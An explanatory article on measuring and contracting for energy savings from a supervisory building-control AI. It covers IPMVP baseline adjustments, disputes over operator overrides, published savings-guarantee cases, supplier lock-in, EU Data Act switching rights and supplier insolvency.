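In the mid-1990s, partners in energy projects often couldn't agree on how to measure the results, according to *Measurement and Verification of Energy and Water Savings* by the Efficiency Valuation Organization (EVO). The International Performance Measurement and Verification Protocol (IPMVP), which EVO maintains, grew out of this problem and was first published in 1997.

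The protocol compares energy use before and after a change, and adjusts the earlier figure to the later conditions. EVO's *IPMVP Core Concepts*, a draft for public comment, gives a formula that amounts to

$$\text{Saving} = E_b + A_r + A_n - E_r$$

$E_b$ is the energy the building used in the baseline period, before the AI, and $E_r$ is the energy it used in the reporting period, with the AI. $A_r$ is the routine adjustment, for things people expect to vary, such as the weather. $A_n$ is the non-routine adjustment, for changes in things they expected to stay the same, such as the size of the building. Either adjustment can be negative.

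As an illustration, suppose an office's records from the year before the AI was installed fit a simple rule: 400 MWh a year whatever the weather, plus 0.36 MWh for each cooling degree-day. (A day that averages 5 °C above a chosen outdoor temperature counts as five degree-days.) This baseline year had 1,500 degree-days. The next year had 1,600, and a tenant opened a server room that used 24 MWh.

| | MWh |
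|---|---|
| Metered use in the baseline year | 940 |
| Routine adjustment for 100 more degree-days | +36 |
| Non-routine adjustment for the server room | +24 |
| **Adjusted baseline** | **1,000** |
| Metered use in the first year with the AI | 920 |
| **Measured saving** | **80** |

Metered energy use fell by only 20 MWh, and the other 60 MWh of savings come from adjustments. The server room accounts for 24 MWh of those, so the supplier will want a separate meter on it, while the owner has little reason to offer one. EVO's *IPMVP Application Guide on Non-Routine Events & Adjustments* describes changes like this as a key risk when savings are calculated from a building's main meter, which records energy use across the whole site.

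How the calculation accounts for a building's use depends on how often that use changes. A hotel can include the number of occupied rooms in the formula alongside the weather. In an office, adding a second working shift would usually be a non-routine change that someone has to notice and calculate separately.

The parties can also meter only the equipment that the AI controls (the protocol's Option B) instead of using the building's main meter (Option C). Here, Option B would leave out most of the effect of the server room. Option A replaces some measurements with estimates, and Option D uses a simulation matched to real readings. A supplier that controls only the chillers should prefer Option B, although that option can miss effects elsewhere, such as fans that work harder because the water is warmer.

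Small savings are hard to detect on the main meter. EVO's rule of thumb is that savings must exceed 10 per cent of the baseline if the parties have only monthly bills. In the example below, the guaranteed saving is 15 per cent but the measured saving is 8 per cent, which is too small to distinguish confidently from ordinary variation. Hourly readings may reveal a smaller saving, but the baseline can still be wrong. The hotel baseline that failed its bias test was off by 7.85 per cent. The same error here would be 78.5 MWh, more than the whole shortfall in dispute.

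If people can easily turn the AI off, the parties can use a simpler method, an on/off test like the alternate-day trials at the Trane plants. The protocol permits these tests and gives a change in control logic as an example. The server room would run whether the AI was on or off, so the parties would not need to adjust for it. They have to repeat the test in different seasons.

The protocol needs careful wording for a supervisory AI, because it lists setpoints among the conditions that people expect to stay the same, and the AI's job is to change setpoints. The contract should therefore fix the room temperature range that the owner requires, say 21 to 24 °C, and leave the chilled-water setpoint to the AI. If the owner later asks for a maximum of 22 °C, that is a non-routine change. The supplier shouldn't receive credit for energy saved by letting rooms go outside the agreed range.

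### A disagreement over $5,400

Suppose the supplier guaranteed a saving of 150 MWh a year in this office. The measured saving was 80 MWh, so the owner claims $8,400 for the missing 70 MWh, at $120 per MWh.

The supplier replies that operators overrode the AI for 2,628 hours, or 30 per cent of the year. The supplier therefore cuts the guarantee by 30 per cent to 105 MWh, which leaves a shortfall of 25 MWh, or $3,000.

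The owner is right if the guarantee applies regardless of overrides, and the supplier is right if the contract reduces the guarantee in proportion to the hours overridden. If the contract specifies neither, the protocol supports a third calculation, a non-routine adjustment meant to reflect the overrides' effect on energy use. Overrides during 30 per cent of the hours do not necessarily lose 30 per cent of the possible savings. For example, an override on a winter night, when the chillers barely run, loses almost none.

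The supplier's calculation is also lopsided, because it removes the override hours from the guarantee but keeps any savings from those hours in the 80 MWh. A fairer comparison removes them from both:

$$\text{Shortfall} = (G - G_o) - (S - S_o)$$

Here $G$ is the guarantee, $S$ is the measured saving, $G_o$ is the part of the guarantee that the parties expected from the override hours, and $S_o$ is what the building saved in those hours. Suppose the building still saved 10 MWh in those hours because the operator had overridden only one of the AI's setpoints. For the same log of 2,628 override hours, the shortfall depends on when the overrides happened. If most came at night, $G_o$ might be 15 MWh and the shortfall 65 MWh, or $7,800. If they came on mild working days, when the AI had the most room to save, $G_o$ might be 60 MWh and the shortfall 20 MWh, or $2,400.

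| Question | Contract term that decides it | Record that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the 1,000 MWh baseline right? | The formula, and who approves adjustments | Weather data, the server room's meter |
| Did overrides cover 30 per cent of hours? | Which setpoints count, and for how long | The BMS log of the setpoint in use |
| Who caused the overrides? | Definitions of each kind of override | The operator's reason, and the readings at the time |
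| How much did they cost? | An agreed way to estimate lost savings | Energy use in similar hours without an override |
| What is a MWh worth? | A fixed price or the actual one | Energy bills |

The last question can matter as much as the others. If the contract uses the actual electricity price, and that price fell to $90, the claims shrink to $6,300 and $2,250.

An expert who charges $1,000 a day would use up the $5,400 difference between the two claims in less than six days. For a guarantee of this size, the parties might do better to agree beforehand on a simple table of the saving they expect per hour in each season. The table would be less accurate than a full analysis, but either party could apply it in an afternoon.

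### Who should pay for an override?

Under the supplier's rule, a 12-hour override costs the owner about $25, which shouldn't stop anyone from protecting a chiller. A contract with a sudden cut-off is more dangerous. If the guarantee ends once overrides exceed 5 per cent of the year, or 438 hours, an owner whose building has already reached 437 hours would lose the entire $8,400 claim after two more. To avoid this, a manager may tell the night operator to leave the AI alone, even if a chiller is making an alarming noise. The effect is similar if the owner ranks operators by how seldom they intervene.

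Excusing the supplier after any override causes the opposite problem. A large building may have 100 points that the AI can command. If operators override each one for only 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least one override is in force for

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

of the year. A supplier that counts every such hour could cut the guarantee from 150 to 55 MWh and owe nothing. A bad AI would also benefit, because operators override it more often and so reduce what its supplier has to deliver.

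A contract can avoid both problems by asking why the override happened and how long the reason lasted.

| Override | Example | Who bears the lost saving |
|---|---|---|
| Justified, because of the AI | The AI's setpoint overheats the rooms | The supplier |
| Justified, for another reason | The owner's humidity sensor fails, or the city needs a cool refuge | The owner, but only for the estimated loss |
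| Mistaken | The operator misreads a screen and overrides a good setpoint | The owner, but only for the estimated loss |
| Forgotten | An override stays in force for weeks after a repair | The owner, unless the supplier saw it and gave no warning |

The contract should judge an override by what the operator knew at the time. Someone who stops the AI because of a fire alarm has acted properly even if the alarm turns out to be false. The operator should only have to record a short reason when the override happens. The parties can classify it later, with an independent engineer deciding if they disagree. The owner's company should pay for any mistake, never the operator, or operators will hesitate to step in.

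The contract should have a separate rule for overrides that someone forgot to remove, because the supplier can often detect them by comparing the setpoint in use with the one its software sent. The rule might require the supplier to warn the owner within two days and, if it doesn't, make it responsible for the savings lost after that.

Suppose engineers estimate that overrides in the office reduced savings by 40 MWh. Justified overrides, all caused by the AI, account for 14 MWh, mistaken ones for 6 and forgotten ones for 20. Of those 20, 15 were lost after the supplier should have sent a warning.

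| Contract rule | Guarantee left (MWh) | Shortfall (MWh) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides never reduce the guarantee | 150 | 70 | $8,400 |
| The supplier answers for overrides its AI caused and for missed warnings | 139 | 59 | $7,080 |
| The supplier answers only for overrides its AI caused | 124 | 44 | $5,280 |
| The guarantee falls with the hours overridden | 105 | 25 | $3,000 |
| Any override cancels the guarantee | 0 | 0 | $0 |

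The second rule gives the supplier a reason to watch for forgotten overrides, and the owner still pays for its staff's mistakes. But the rule depends on estimates, and the supplier may dispute the 14 MWh. Both sides would probably accept that the AI fell short, because it would have saved only about 120 MWh even if nobody had overridden it.

### Disputes on record

In an energy performance contract, a company installs improvements and guarantees a certain amount of savings. Published disputes over these guarantees mostly concern ordinary equipment. GAO's *Energy Savings*, a 2015 report by the US Congress's audit office, comes closest to the dispute over overrides. It examined 20 such projects in federal buildings.

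In eight of the 20 projects, the agency that used the building had changed the operating hours or temperature setpoints of its heating and cooling. The contractors did not subtract the lost savings, because their contracts generally didn't require it. For 14 of the projects, the contractors' reports included savings that the agencies' own actions had prevented. The reports showed 19 of the 20 projects meeting or exceeding the guarantee.

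These contracts settle the question in the contractor's favour by counting savings that would have happened if the agency had kept to the plan. In the office example, a supplier that blamed every override on the owner would report 120 MWh instead of 80. The owner would see a 30 MWh shortfall in the report and might never learn about the other 40. GAO found that agencies often didn't know how much they had lost, partly because the reports didn't give the amount.

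Where agencies had estimates, the changed hours and setpoints generally reduced savings by a negligible amount, which is another reason to be wary of a supplier that cuts a guarantee in proportion to hours. Other changes reduced savings much more. The Air Force removed sewer equipment at one site, and about 40 per cent of that project's reported annual savings was not achieved. At an Energy Department project, gas became cheaper than the contract had assumed, and real savings were about 44 per cent below the reported ones. GAO did not choose the 20 projects to be representative, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

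An owner can also have a guarantee and fail to use it. FEDweek describes an audit of seven projects at the General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings. Two of the projects had not saved enough to cover their payments, but the agency kept paying in full.

The best-known court case comes from Jackson, Mississippi. In 2012, the city hired Siemens for $90 million to install 60,000 automated water meters and a new billing system, and to repair its water and sewer works. In its *Plaintiff's First Amended Complaint* (2019), the city alleged that Siemens had promised the project would pay for itself, and that more than 20,000 meters were not working correctly at handover.

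The allegations about the guarantee are the most useful for a building owner. The contract listed $122 million of guaranteed savings over 15 years. According to the city, about 65 per cent of this was savings that the contract assumed would occur, such as lower maintenance costs, and that nobody would measure. Siemens measured the rest itself and did not compare it with the money the city collected. The city also had to pay $4.5 million for this measurement, and the guarantee lapsed if it stopped paying.

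These claims never went to trial. The city had sought more than $450 million, and in February 2020 the mayor announced a settlement of $89.8 million, the Jackson Free Press reported. Siemens admitted no wrongdoing and later said "the project did not end as either party hoped", according to CBS News' *Everything went wrong*. The settlement therefore doesn't show whether the guarantee was as empty as the city alleged.

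Recovering the contract price did not restore the city's finances. The city's lawyers, Lightfoot, Franklin & White, put its net proceeds at $59.8 million (*Lightfoot Secures Significant Settlement for City of Jackson in Siemens Lawsuit*, 2020), and CBS News reported a legal fee of $30 million. The city had borrowed to pay Siemens in advance and will be repaying that loan until 2040. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that the city began replacing the meters that year.

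Monticello, Arkansas, also paid Siemens in advance for water meters and pipes. The city recovered $4.6 million of its $6.7 million under a 2016 settlement, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Siemens, city settle water suit* (2016). Siemens kept the rest for work it had already done. An owner who pays out of savings as they come in has less money to recover in a dispute.

A dispute can also start with the savings forecast. Siemens paid $1,086,430 to resolve allegations that it used inaccurate data to calculate expected savings at two public housing sites in Hamtramck, Michigan, according to *Siemens Industry Inc pay over 1 million resolve False Claims Act allegations*, an announcement from the US housing department's inspector general (HUD OIG).

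None of these cases concerns AI in buildings. They show how guarantees fail, but not how a judge or arbitrator would treat an AI's decision or an operator's override. Disputes over AI in buildings may have occurred without becoming public, because companies can settle or arbitrate in private.

### Keeping the building running

If the owner withholds part of the fee, the supplier may threaten to turn off the AI. Turning it off without warning may have the same effect as a server failure, leaving the AI's last commands in force. The contract should require written notice, perhaps 30 days, and a planned return of control with an operator present. It can also forbid suspension during a frost or a heatwave. To make a threat less likely, the owner could pay the undisputed part of the fee and place the disputed part with a neutral third party.

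The supplier has little power over an owner whose fallback runs locally. The owner can check this by blocking the supplier's connection for a day, as in a takeover drill, and seeing what stops working. The fallback may still need a licence that the supplier renews online every month.

A supplier or integrator that holds the passwords can have more power than the contract gives it. If only the integrator has the administrator password for the BMS, the owner can't remove the AI's account or let a new company connect. The owner should hold its own administrator login for the BMS and for any device that links it to the cloud, and test both twice a year. When the contract ends, the owner should close the old supplier's accounts on the day of the handback.

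Both the owner and the supplier need the records during a dispute. Once either announces one, the contract should require both to keep their existing logs and the supplier to save every version of the model from the disputed period. The supplier should also keep sending the owner a daily copy of the log, even if a fee is late.

Moving to another supplier takes time because the new one has to connect to the building and train or adjust its own model. The owner can ask the old supplier for a few months of paid support, including a list of every point the AI could command, its operating limits and the reasons for them. Running the new AI in shadow mode during those months, without letting it control the building, would reveal missing data while the old supplier is still available to explain it.

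### What the EU Data Act adds

Owners in the European Union have some of these rights by law. The Data Act covers access to data from equipment and switching between cloud services. Most of it has applied since 12 September 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *EU Data Act* (2025).

The European Union's Data Act defines a connected product as an item that collects data about its use or surroundings and can communicate it. A modern chiller or thermostat fits this description. The Act lets the product's user receive data about its performance, use and environment. The user can be the owner or someone with a contractual right to use the product, so a tenant who leases a chiller may qualify.

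The Act also covers data from a "related service", which includes software that someone connects later to "add to, update or adapt" a product's functions. A supervisory AI arguably does this when it changes a chiller's setpoints. If so, the owner has rights to the AI service's data as well as the chiller's readings.

The switching rules apply to "data processing services", which give customers on-demand access to a shared pool of computing resources. Goodwin's *Navigating the EU Data Act* (2025) explains that this includes some software services, depending on how the service works and what part data plays in it. The rules may therefore cover an AI that runs in the supplier's cloud, but probably not one that runs only on a computer in the basement.

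DLA Piper (2025) notes an exception for services whose main features the provider built for one customer and doesn't offer widely. A supplier might claim this exception by arguing that every building's AI is custom-made, but that argument looks weak if the supplier sells the same software to hundreds of owners and only trains a separate model for each.

Where the rules apply, the supplier can't demand more than two months' notice to start a switch. It then has 30 days to move the data, or up to seven months if 30 days is technically unfeasible, according to Linklaters' *EU*. Article 25, as reproduced by the German data-protection firm DATUREX, gives the customer at least 30 more days to retrieve data. A switch could therefore take about four months or as long as ten, and the parties must keep the service going in the meantime. An owner who wants a new AI in place before the summer may have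 to give notice the previous autumn.

Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts* explains that the customer may move to another provider or bring the service onto its own premises. Another part of Article 25, quoted by DATUREX, requires the supplier to support the customer's exit strategy with all relevant information. The supplier must also tell customers about known risks to the continuity of the service, according to Mondaq's *Data Act deep dive part 3*.

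Suppliers may withhold data about the internal workings of their service if releasing it would endanger trade secrets, as long as this doesn't impede or delay the owner's switch to another supplier. A supplier could well put the trained model in this category. The owner would then leave with years of readings but no model, and the next supplier would have to train its own. An owner who wants the model should secure the right to it in the contract.

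DLA Piper writes that the right to switch also covers contracts from before September 2025. Kennedys' *From hitch to switch* says that providers will generally be unable to charge for switching from 12 January 2027. But Goodwin notes that the Act does not ban fixed terms or early termination fees, though it raises doubts about disproportionate fees. An owner who leaves in the second year of a five-year contract may therefore still owe a termination fee. Several of these legal summaries date from 2025, so the owner should check for later amendments before relying on a deadline.

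The Act helps an owner obtain evidence and leave, but it doesn't decide who caused an override or who owes the $8,400.

### If the supplier goes bankrupt

A right to 30 days of data retrieval is worth little if an insolvent supplier has already stopped paying for its servers. A savings guarantee may also be worth little, because the owner could have to wait alongside other creditors and recover only part of the money. The details depend on each country's insolvency law. An owner who relies on a large guarantee can ask for a bond from a bank or insurer, which pays if the supplier can't.

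The owner can also have the supplier deposit its software and latest model with an independent company, which releases them if the supplier fails. This is only useful if someone else can run them, so the deposit should include the installation instructions, the operating limits and a permanent licence. An outside engineer should try to start the system from the deposit once a year, without the supplier's help. For a small office, that test could cost more than the AI saves, so the owner may reasonably choose to keep a good fallback and its own copy of the data, and accept losing the AI.
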